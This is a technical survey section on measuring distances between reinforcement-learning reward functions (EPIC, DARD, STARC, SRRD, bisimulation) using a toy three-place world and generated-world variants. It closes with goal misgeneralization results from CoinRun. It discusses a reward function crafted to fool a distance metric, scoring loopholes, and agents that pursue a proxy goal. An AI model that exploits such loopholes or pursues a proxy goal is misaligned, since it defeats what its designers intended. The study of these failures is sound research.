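The setting may still be worth including on a map meant for choosing training worlds. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on six environments together, once with the states as text and once with them as images. Compared with training a separate model on each environment, joint training lowered average performance by 1.3% with text and by 10.7% with images. The rules were the same in both versions, so a world's appearance can affect how well it can be trained together with others, even if it doesn't change the incentive.

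COIN is much harder to place without a reward log, because a recording of the direct walk looks the same as in BASE and the model has to guess the goal. It might choose the door because the agent stops there, or the coin because games usually reward players for collecting coins. If it chooses the same goal for both worlds, the descriptions won't distinguish them, and one will be wrong. Two descriptions of the same world can also differ as much as descriptions of different worlds if the model's choice varies. A researcher can check for this variation by having the model describe one episode several times and measuring the distances between the descriptions.

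CARRIED matches BASE in every field because only a wrong press would reveal the moving floor. Even after a wrong press, the description must list button presses separately from movement, since a model given only the video would write that the agent walked right.

Even a reward log doesn't establish what COIN rewards. The log shows a reward of 1 on the third press, but that reward could be for the coin, the cell or the number of steps. If the world is written as code, the researcher can give the model the reward function itself, which removes the need to guess.

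## When two reward functions set the same task

A developer may find it hard to tell whether two worlds' reward functions set the same task, even when able to read both. This is because functions that differ on almost every transition can still train the same behaviour, while changing a single reward can reverse what an agent learns.

One way to test whether two reward functions set the same task is to train an agent on one and score it on the other. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It needs a full training run, and a poor score may only mean that the training failed. A good score can mislead too. Suppose outcome A earns the most under both functions, but B comes second under one and C under the other. Agents trained on either function go to A, so the functions seem equivalent. If A later becomes unreachable,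 one function trains agents to choose B and the other trains them to choose C.

### Three places and a door

Subtracting one reward function from another is also a poor test, as a small world shows. Three places, L, M and D, are in a row, and the agent moves between them by pressing left or right. A wall blocks the agent if it presses left in L. D is a door, and an agent that goes through it can't come back. The discount factor is 0.9.

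| Key press | Agent ends up in | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in L | L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right in L | M | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Left in M | L | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Right in M | D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either key in D | D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R₁ rewards the agent only for entering the door. R₂ and R₃ both add 0.45 for stepping from L to M, as a designer might do to encourage progress. R₂ also subtracts 0.5 whenever the agent leaves M, in either direction.

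If each column is treated as a list of numbers, the straight-line distance from R₁ to R₂ is √(0.45² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.84, and the distance from R₁ to R₃ is 0.45, so R₃ is closer to R₁ by this measure. But an agent that starts in L can either leave through the door or pace between L and M forever, and judged by the returns of these two plans, R₂ is the closer match.

| Plan | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
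| Leave | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Pace | 0 | 0 | 2.37 |

Under R₃, pacing earns 0.45 on every other step, for a total of 0.45(1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.45/0.19 = 2.37. An agent trained on R₃ would never leave. Under R₂, the agent loses 0.5 one step after each bonus. Discounted by one step, that loss is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which cancels the bonus, so pacing earns nothing.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give two general reasons to distrust the raw distance between reward functions. Multiplying a reward function by a million produces a function that is very far from the original but ranks policies the same way. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 produces two functions that are almost equal but reward opposite behaviour.

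### Changes that keep the policy ordering

Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π. Two reward functions have the same policy ordering if J ranks every pair of policies the same way under both, including ties. This is stricter than having the same best policy.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem that Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). For fixed dynamics and a fixed discount, two reward functions order policies the same way exactly when some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states and actions, where an agent can reach every state.

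**Potential shaping** gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

R₂ is R₁ with this kind of shaping, where the potential is 0.5 at M and 0 elsewhere. Along a trajectory, the payment for entering a state cancels the charge for leaving it one step later. After T steps, all that remains of the additions is

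γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In an endless episode the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control.

Episodes in generated worlds do end, often at a time limit, and then the first term matters. If the three-place world stopped after one key press, an agent in L would earn 0.45 for pressing right under R₂ but nothing for pressing either key under R₁. A designer can prevent this by setting the potential to 0 in every state where an episode can end.

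The discount in the shaping formula must also match the one used in training. Suppose the designer sets the potential at M to 5, calculates the shaping with a discount of 0.9, and then trains an agent with a discount of 0.8. The step from L to M gives a reward of 4.5, stepping back gives −5, and leaving through the door gives −4. Pacing has a discounted return of (4.5 − 0.8 × 5)/(1 − 0.8²) = 1.39, and leaving has a return of 4.5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.3, so the agent learns to pace. Skalse and Abate show that any mismatch in the discount, however small, can change the ordering if the potential is large enough.

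**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same number c > 0, so R′ = cR. This multiplies every policy's return by c.

**S′-redistribution** moves payments between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps their average the same:

E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)],

where S′ is the next state, drawn according to the world's dynamics. Suppose the right key in L slips one time in five and leaves the agent where it is. Paying 1 for reaching M and nothing for slipping gives an average of 0.8 per press. Paying 0.5 for reaching M and 2 for slipping gives the same average. The agent chooses the key but not whether it slips, so no policy gains from the change.

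In the original three-place world, keys never slip, so redistribution affects only transitions that can't happen, such as a jump from L straight to D. The reward for that jump can be any number without affecting the task.

The proof that no other changes are possible starts from the fact that expected return is a linear function of a policy's occupancy. Two such functions, J₁ and J₂, can rank all the achievable occupancies in the same order only if J₂ = aJ₁ + b, with a > 0. Scaling accounts for a, and shaping with the same potential at every starting state accounts for b. Any remaining difference changes no policy's return, and shaping and redistribution account for all such differences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly shows that, among individual trajectories that start in the same state, shaping and scaling correspond exactly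 to multiplying every return by a positive number and adding a constant.

Two reward functions that rank policies the same way can still differ in how easily an agent learns from them. R₂ rewards the agent for its first step towards the door, whereas R₁ gives no feedback until the agent goes through it. Designers use shaping to make learning easier in this way. Worlds that share a task in this sense can therefore differ in difficulty.

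### A standard form for each function

To measure how far apart two tasks are, Skalse and colleagues first convert each reward function to a standard form, which they call a canonical form. Their simplest method is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). A researcher fixes any policy and computes V(s), the expected return from state s under that policy. The standard form is then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

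which has the same value for every s′. It measures how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start. The average over S′ removes any redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), and substituting this into the formula cancels every potential.

Suppose the fixed policy presses each key half the time. Under R₁ the values satisfy

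V(L) = ½ × 0.9V(L) + ½ × 0.9V(M) and V(M) = ½ × 0.9V(L) + ½ × 1,

so V(L) = 0.647 and V(M) = 0.791. Pressing right in M then has a standard value of 1 − 0.791 = 0.209. The same calculation for the other keys and functions gives this table, with 0 for both keys in D.

| Function | V(L) | V(M) | Left in L | Right in L | Left in M | Right in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0.647 | 0.791 | −0.065 | 0.065 | −0.209 | 0.209 |
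| R₂ | 0.647 | 0.291 | −0.065 | 0.065 | −0.209 | 0.209 |
| R₃ | 1.295 | 1.083 | −0.129 | 0.129 | 0.083 | −0.083 |

R₁ and R₂ have identical standard forms. Under R₃, right is still the better key in L, but left is now the better key in M.

The last step removes scale by dividing each list by its length (0.309 for R₁ and R₂, 0.217 for R₃). Half the straight-line distance between the rescaled lists is 0 for R₁ and R₂, and about 0.80 for R₁ and R₃.

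Skalse and Abate use this halved scale, on which 0 means that two reward functions order policies the same way and 1 means that they order them the opposite way. Unrelated functions are about 0.71 apart, because perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart and the scale halves that distance. Skalse and Abate put unrelated functions at about 0.5, but 0.5 is the distance between an ordinary reward function and one under which every policy earns the same. R₃, at 0.80, is therefore a little closer to the opposite of R₁ than an unrelated function would be.

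The distance from R₁ to R₃ depends on the fixed policy, and is 0.88 if that policy always presses right. The distance from R₁ to R₂ is 0 whichever policy is fixed.

### EPIC: comparing rewards without the dynamics

Gleave and colleagues had earlier proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which uses a different standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

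Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the reward for every transition out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels the effect. The term for s′ likewise cancels the effect of the potential of s′, and the last term cancels constant shifts.

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between two functions' standard forms over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

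D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 to 1. It ignores potential shaping and positive scaling but not S′-redistribution. Since S and S′ are independent, the formula includes transitions that no action can produce, so it needs no information about the dynamics.

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on regret. If an agent follows the best policy for R_B in place of the best policy for R_A, the return it loses under R_A is at most

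16K‖R_A‖₂ D/(1 − γ).

‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the rewards over the coverage distribution. K has to be large enough that, for every transition and time step, K times the transition's coverage probability is at least the probability that either best policy makes that transition at that time. With uniform coverage, the number of states squared times the number of actions is enough, whatever the dynamics.

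The guarantee can be too loose to help. In the three-place world, with uniform coverage and a reward of 1 for entering D from anywhere else, the EPIC distance from R₁ to R₃ is only 0.22. K is 3² × 2 = 18, so the limit is about 300. But an agent starting in L can lose at most 0.9 under R₁, and pacing loses the full 0.9.

In tests on simulated control tasks, EPIC reliably identified equivalent reward functions. In one task, an agent on a line tries to reach the middle. EPIC gave a distance below 0.001 between a reward function and its shaped version, while a simpler method, which correlates the two functions' returns over many episodes, gave a distance of 0.56. Shaping changes an episode's return by the potential of its starting state, so the returns of equivalent functions are not perfectly correlated when starting states vary.

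Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward function called Mirage to defeat EPIC. It matches the true reward in a maze except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. EPIC's distance between the two functions was 0.017 with coverage from random actions and 0.00005 with coverage from an expert, because these policies rarely or never reached the spot. A mixture of the two policies did reach it, and the distance rose to 0.397. EPIC could likewise miss a scoring loophole in a generated world if the coverage distribution leaves it out.

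### DARD: staying close to possible transitions

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) describes an impossible transition in which a home robot teleports across a room. A reward function written as code returns a definite reward for such a transition, but a neural network trained to assign rewards may return an arbitrary one, because its training data contain no impossible transitions. EPIC includes these transitions in its averages, so errors on them can dominate the distance it computes.

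Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the dynamics to choose the transitions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC, and DARD also ignores shaping and scaling. The final term can still include impossible transitions. For the step from M to L in the three-place world, S′ can be D and S″ can be M, so the average includes a reward for coming back through the door.

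Wulfe and colleagues compared the methods in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. The table shows each function's distance from the true reward function, measured on data from random actions, and the true return of agents trained on that function. The regression model learned from numerical reward labels, and the preference model learned from comparisons between episodes.

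| Reward function | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Same, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression model | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preference model | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

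Noise that no agent could encounter was enough to produce a large EPIC distance. In Reacher, EPIC also rated the preference model as closer to the true reward than the regression model was, although agents trained on the preference model earned less than half the return of those trained on the regression model. DARD ranked the two models correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 were too close to suggest such a large difference in return.

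DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, as in robot simulations with very short time steps, because subtracting the neighbours' average leaves mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a limit on regret. According to Skalse and colleagues, it is unclear whether DARD's standard form always ranks policies in the same order as the original function. They construct a three-state world in which two reward functions set the same task, since the functions differ only on impossible transitions, but DARD gives them a positive distance.

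### STARC and why EPIC is unsound

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions. Each one uses a linear map to put both functions into a standard form that removes shaping and S′-redistribution, divides each result by some measure of its length, and takes the distance between them. The VAL calculation for R₁, R₂ and R₃ is one example. Every STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two functions order policies the same way.

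Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if it limits how badly one reward function can mislead an agent by the measure of another. For any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), a sound distance satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the return lost under R₁ when an agent switches to a policy that is at least as good under R₂. The bracket is the full range of returns available under R₁, so the inequality limits the loss as a share of that range. The constant U can depend on the world but not on the two reward functions.

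Conversely, a distance is complete if, for some constant L > 0, there are always two such policies where switching from one to the other loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then guarantees that a harmful switch exists. Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances are sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. This leaves little room for a fundamentally better measure of worst-case regret. But those factors can be large, so the theorem doesn't settle which distance works best in practice.

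EPIC isn't sound, because its bound on regret grows with the size of the rewards rather than with the range of returns an agent can achieve. For example, suppose two reward functions both assign 100 to the impossible jump from L to D, but one assigns 1 to the ordinary step from M to D and the other assigns -1. The jump never happens, so the functions rank all policies in opposite orders. But the shared reward of 100 dominates the correlation, and with uniform coverage the EPIC distance is only 0.009. Raising that reward brings the distance arbitrarily close to 0 while the regret stays at the full range of returns, so no constant U can work.

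EPIC isn't complete either. Skalse and Abate show that S′-redistribution alone can turn any reward function into two others whose EPIC distance is almost 1, although all three set the same task in the given dynamics. The distance can be above 0 even when two functions order policies the same way in every possible world. Suppose only one key press in one state is rewarded. One function gives a reward of 1 if the agent then stays put and 0.1 if it moves to a second state, and the other function swaps the two rewards. Under both, a policy's return is proportional to how often it presses that key, whatever the dynamics, but the EPIC distance is above 0.

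### Two tests of the distances

Skalse and colleagues tested the methods on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated worlds, each with 32 states and 4 actions. They drew random reward functions and then moved from one to another in 16 small steps, so the pairs ranged from nearly identical to unrelated. For each pair, they found the best policy under each function and measured its regret, the share of the available return that it lost under the other function. The table shows how closely each distance correlated with regret.

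The columns differ in how they measure length and distance. L2 is the ordinary straight-line measure, while L1 adds the absolute values of the entries. The last column uses unweighted L1 for the length but weights each transition by its probability when computing the distance.

| Standard form | L2 | L1 | L1, weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.515 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
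| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

The L2 column contains EPIC and DARD as originally designed, and VAL beats both. VAL performed better than EPIC's standard form in 40 of 42 combinations of length and distance. The choice of combination also mattered, with one lowering the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.052.

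The advantage of a true STARC distance is less clear in the last column. A version of DARD reaches 0.861, slightly above VAL's L2 result, and a version of VAL that doesn't remove S′-redistribution scores highest. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by probability has much the same effect as removing it, since impossible transitions get no weight.

The test also favours methods that ignore impossible transitions. An action led to about five of the 32 states on average, but the reward functions had entries for all 32, so roughly 84% of each function covered transitions that practically never happened. EPIC might do better where rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches.

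The second test used Reacher, which has continuous states, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. These distances are not halved and run from 0 to 2.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
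| Negative of the reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the first is far from its true value of 0. Skalse and colleagues think this is because the calculation adds up absolute differences, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. A developer who took every distance above 0.5 to mean different tasks would count one task as two. The developer could estimate the distance between each function and shaped copies of itself to see how large a distance noise alone can produce.

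### One world or every possible world

EPIC includes impossible transitions deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible where the agent is later used. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a small grid. When every move goes as intended, both have the same best policy. When the agent can slip, only the best policy under Cliff takes a detour to avoid falling off an edge. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27, but training on a grid without slips would suggest that they are equivalent.

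They also tested this by learning reward functions in one maze and then training new agents on them in a maze with the wall in a different place. The functions with a low EPIC distance from the true reward still produced good agents, and those with a high distance produced poor ones.

Skalse and colleagues reply that depending on the dynamics isn't a serious limitation. VAL requires only the ability to take actions and observe what follows, not a formula for the dynamics, so it can be computed wherever an agent can train. If the agent will work in a different environment, a researcher can compute the distance with that environment's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues also describe distances that don't depend on the dynamics, but these have weaker guarantees.

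Skalse and Abate give an example in which the dynamics determine whether two reward functions set the same task. Both functions reward an agent on a grid according to the direction it actually moves. If moves slip diagonally in a certain way, both give an average reward of 1 for pressing right and −1 for pressing left. If moves never slip, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left, so no single distance between the functions is correct for both grids. Gleave and colleagues likewise accept that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. In CARRIED, for example, actions don't affect where the agent goes, so even opposite rewards for reaching places cause no regret.

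A map of what agents learn in generated worlds should compare reward functions using each world's own dynamics, since the agent practises only there. EPIC is more useful when a developer plans to reuse one reward function in many worlds, including some that don't exist yet. Both approaches require matching states and actions. They also require a reward function that the developer can evaluate for any transition, which recorded episodes don't provide.

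The calculation can be simple when worlds are written as code. BASE and COIN have the same dynamics, and an agent can reach ten combinations of cell and remaining presses before its last press. With VAL, a random policy and a discount of 0.9, the halved distance between the two worlds is 0.59. This distance separates them without running any episodes, while occupancy put them at the same point for any policy that ignores rewards. REDRAWN is at distance 0 from BASE once the developer matches the cells of the ice cave to those of the forest.

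CARRIED has the same reward function as BASE, so EPIC gives them a distance of 0, which is correct for a map of tasks. VAL can also produce a map of incentives if the developer computes each world's standard form with that world's own dynamics. The buttons in CARRIED are equally good, so every entry in its standard form is 0, and its halved distance from BASE is 0.5. STARC's theorems cover only pairs of reward functions under the same dynamics, so they guarantee nothing about regret for this comparison.

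## Inferring rewards from episodes, and what episodes leave out

STARC and similar distances compare reward functions that a developer can evaluate for any transition. Generated worlds rarely come with such a function. The reward may be a judge model's score for a video, or the developer may know only the rewards that agents earned. Two worlds also seldom have the same states and actions.

### Turning a judge's score into rewards

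SIMA 2's judge gives one score per finished video. A developer who needs a reward for every step can have the judge score the episode so far after each step and count the increase as that step's reward. If J(h) is the score for the history h, then

rₜ = J(hₜ₊₁) − J(hₜ).

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the score for the opening frame. This is potential shaping of the final score, with J as the potential, so it doesn't change the task.

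But the state still has to include the whole history, and two episodes almost never have identical histories. So most transitions in the data occur only once, and most possible transitions don't occur.

### Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance

Missing transitions are common even in simple worlds. A 10 by 10 grid with four actions has 40,000 combinations of starting cell, action and destination. An agent that moves one cell at a time can produce at most 400 of them.

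*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows how missing transitions affect EPIC. EPIC averages the reward for leaving a state over all destinations. If there are eight destinations but the data contain only two, the usual estimate adds up two rewards and still divides by eight, so it removes only a quarter of the state's potential.

One test of this added random shaping to a constant reward 1,000 times in a world with eight states. All the versions set the same task, so EPIC's standard form should give a transition the same value every time. It did when the data was complete, but the value had a standard deviation of 2.84 with 33% of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

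Their alternative, Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses a longer standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ stands for states that follow s′, S₂ for states that follow s, S₃ for all the starting states in the data, and S₄ for their successors. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The terms up to S₄ remove the potentials of s and s′ but leave those of S₁ to S₄. Each of the last four terms cancels one of these, and the potentials of S₅ and S₆ cancel out. The distance is then based on the Pearson correlation, as in EPIC.

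Only the last two terms pair states that may not follow each other. The data still contain some of these transitions, because S₃ includes every state in S₂ and S₄ includes every state in S₁. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that SRRD's limit on leftover shaping is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. The proof assumes that the data contain nearly all the relevant transitions that follow the dynamics, which may not hold for a handful of episodes.

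Experiments on a 20 by 20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself, using between 1 and 2,000 episodes. The correct distance between the two is 0, and SRRD approached it with less data than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data covered less than 10% of the combinations, however many episodes were collected. EPIC then did hardly better than a plain correlation of the raw rewards.

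They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, by finding the most similar labelled examples. The table shows accuracy for six of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type. AIRL is a method for inferring rewards from behaviour.

| Domain and rewards | Raw rewards | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, hand-written | 69.8% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 75.8% |
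| Bouncing Balls, hand-written | 46.5% | 47.3% | 52.0% | 55.2% |
| StarCraft II, game score | 65.5% | 67.4% | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| StarCraft II, AIRL | 75.1% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Robot handling, AIRL | 85.9% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| Hospital records, hand-written | 53.5% | 56.5% | 57.3% | 59.2% |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. Its lead was generally smaller on inferred rewards than on hand-written ones, some of which included random shaping that SRRD is designed to remove. The labels identified agents, so the results don't show that SRRD would group worlds by task. The comparison also left out VAL, which needs value estimates that can take about as much computation as training a policy.

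SRRD makes better use of incomplete data, but it can't supply unrecorded rewards. If every recorded reward is 0, the correlation is undefined.

### Matching the states of different worlds

All these distances also require matching the states of one world to those of the other. REDRAWN is easy to align with BASE because both have five cells, but a developer comparing a kitchen with a spaceship has no list of which states correspond.

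One option is to describe both worlds with the same features. Visús and colleagues describe a method that treats each reward as a weighted sum of features and compares the weights by cosine similarity. With the features "enters the door" and "touches the coin", the weights are (1, 0) for BASE and REDRAWN and (0, 1) for COIN. The similarity is therefore 1 between BASE and REDRAWN and 0 between BASE and COIN, which is correct for a map of tasks. The method assumes that the features include everything the rewards depend on, and that the encoder recognises a door in an ice cave as a door.

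Bisimulation instead compares states by their consequences. Two states are close if the same action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between state s in one world and state s′ in another as

d(s, s′) = max over a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γW(P₁(s, a), P₂(s′, a)) }.

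W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states, using d as the distance between states. Because d appears on both sides, the calculation starts with d = 0 everywhere and repeats until the values settle. Tao and colleagues prove that the best possible returns from s and s′ differ by at most d(s, s′).

This version requires both worlds to have the same actions. In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the same researchers remove that requirement by comparing each action with its closest counterpart in the other world. The table gives both distances from BASE's starting state to that of each variant, with a discount of 0.9.

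| Compared with BASE | Same buttons | Closest counterparts | Difference in best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDRAWN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| REVERSED | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| CARRIED | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| COIN | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

REVERSED is a mirror image of BASE, so swapping the buttons makes the two worlds identical. Treating them as identical is correct for judging whether they pose the same abstract problem, but a map of incentives should distinguish them.

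Bisimulation distance also depends on the size of rewards. If the door in BASE gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, the distance from the original would be 9 × 0.729 = 6.56, although the task would be the same. Reward shaping has a similar effect, so a developer would need to standardise the rewards first.

Tao and colleagues also bound the regret of an agent that moves from one world to another. With a discount of 0.9 and the best matching of states and actions, the bound is 20 times the largest distance between matched states, plus 19 times the agent's regret in the original world. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when the distance is well below 0.5.

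A homomorphism is a stricter kind of match that maps each state and action of one world to a state and action of the other, so that rewards and transition probabilities agree exactly. *ASPECT* (2026) considers a case where only the labels of things change, as when an ice cave replaces a forest, and substituting the labels is enough. *TERRA* (2026) points out that such a map almost never exists between unrelated worlds, and so measures how far a proposed map falls short of exact agreement.

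Researchers can also learn the map. The method in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (2026) learns one map for states and another for actions, so an agent can reuse action values from an earlier world. Learning the map is useful for transfer but risky for measurement, because a flexible map that makes two worlds' rewards agree as well as possible can hide the difference the developer is looking for, as with REVERSED.

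Gromov–Wasserstein matching doesn't compare states across worlds at all, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* recommends it when the two worlds have different sensors or bodies. It looks for a matching that preserves distances within each world, by minimising

E[ |d₁(x, x′) − d₂(y, y′)|² ],

where x is matched with y, and x′ with y′. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, used it to train agents by imitating an expert with a different body. It assumes that the distances within each world are meaningful, and it has the same trouble with mirror images. A successful walk covers four neighbouring cells in both BASE and REVERSED, so the walks match perfectly. A developer can prevent this by fixing a few matches by hand, such as door to door.

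No published work seems to test these methods on a collection of generated worlds. Tao and colleagues used randomly constructed decision problems and a wireless-network task, and Fickinger and colleagues used simulated control tasks. Bisimulation would be hardest to apply to video worlds, because it needs estimates of the rewards and of where each action leads.

### One behaviour, many rewards

When the rewards are missing altogether, a developer might try to infer them from what a trained agent does. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Its basic problem is partial identifiability, meaning that many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

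In the direct walk that BASE and COIN share, four presses of "right" are optimal whether the reward comes from the door, the coin, or both. More episodes from the same agent don't help distinguish these cases, since every episode is the same.

How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its rewards depends on how it chooses its actions. Suppose an agent always picks outcome A over B and C. A must be at least as good as the others, but the agent's choices don't show how B compares with C. Now suppose the agent makes mistakes, and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. If it picks A, B and C 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time, Q must be one unit higher for A than for B, and one unit higher for B than for C.

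Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if an agent makes mistakes in this way, its behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which changes how policies rank. The behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally determines which actions are best, but usually not how the remaining policies rank.

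The favourable result depends on modelling the agent's mistakes correctly. Skalse and Abate show that the policy ordering is still correct if the assumed error rate is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. There is no particular reason to expect agents trained in generated worlds to make mistakes in the way the model assumes.

Two reward functions that lead to the same behavior in one world can also lead to different behavior in another, even if the dynamics barely differ. Suppose a key works 80% of the time and slips 20% of the time. One reward function gives −999 when the key works and 4,001 when it slips, and another gives 1,001 and −3,999. Both average 1 per press, so agents treat the key the same way under either. If the key slips 21% of the time instead, the averages become 51 and −49, so the first function encourages agents to press the key and the second discourages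 them.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. If the second world differs even slightly in its dynamics or, where actions matter, in its discount, then the reward functions that explain any given behaviour include pairs whose distance in that world is at or arbitrarily near the maximum of 1. Their theorem describes the worst case, and most reward functions that people write don't contain such extreme values. Still, an inferred reward is guaranteed only for the world in which the agent acted.

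### Agents that run past the coin

Trained agents face the same ambiguity, even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which only collecting the coin gives a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

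A success rate alone can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. But a simple program that always moved right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The trained agent's small lead may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training levels help. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained on levels with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

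*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for whether a level can correct a wrong goal. A level fails to distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. By this test, COIN can't correct an agent whose goal is to reach the door, but BASE can correct an agent whose goal is to touch the coin and that may turn back afterward.

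Experiments in three maze games varied the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. With levels drawn at random, agents learned the wrong goal unless that share was about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. A few informative worlds in a training set may therefore have little effect, even though each one rewards the right behaviour.

It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents trained to reach objects such as a red cross tended to favour shape over colour. They also found that an agent's first goal could still influence its choices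 after training on a second one.

A map of worlds based on reward functions can therefore differ from one based on agents' behaviour. CoinRun with the coin at the end rewards agents for collecting coins, but they learn to run right. A map of tasks should place it with other coin-collecting worlds, while a map based on agents' responses might place it with races.

### Exploits that no agent has found

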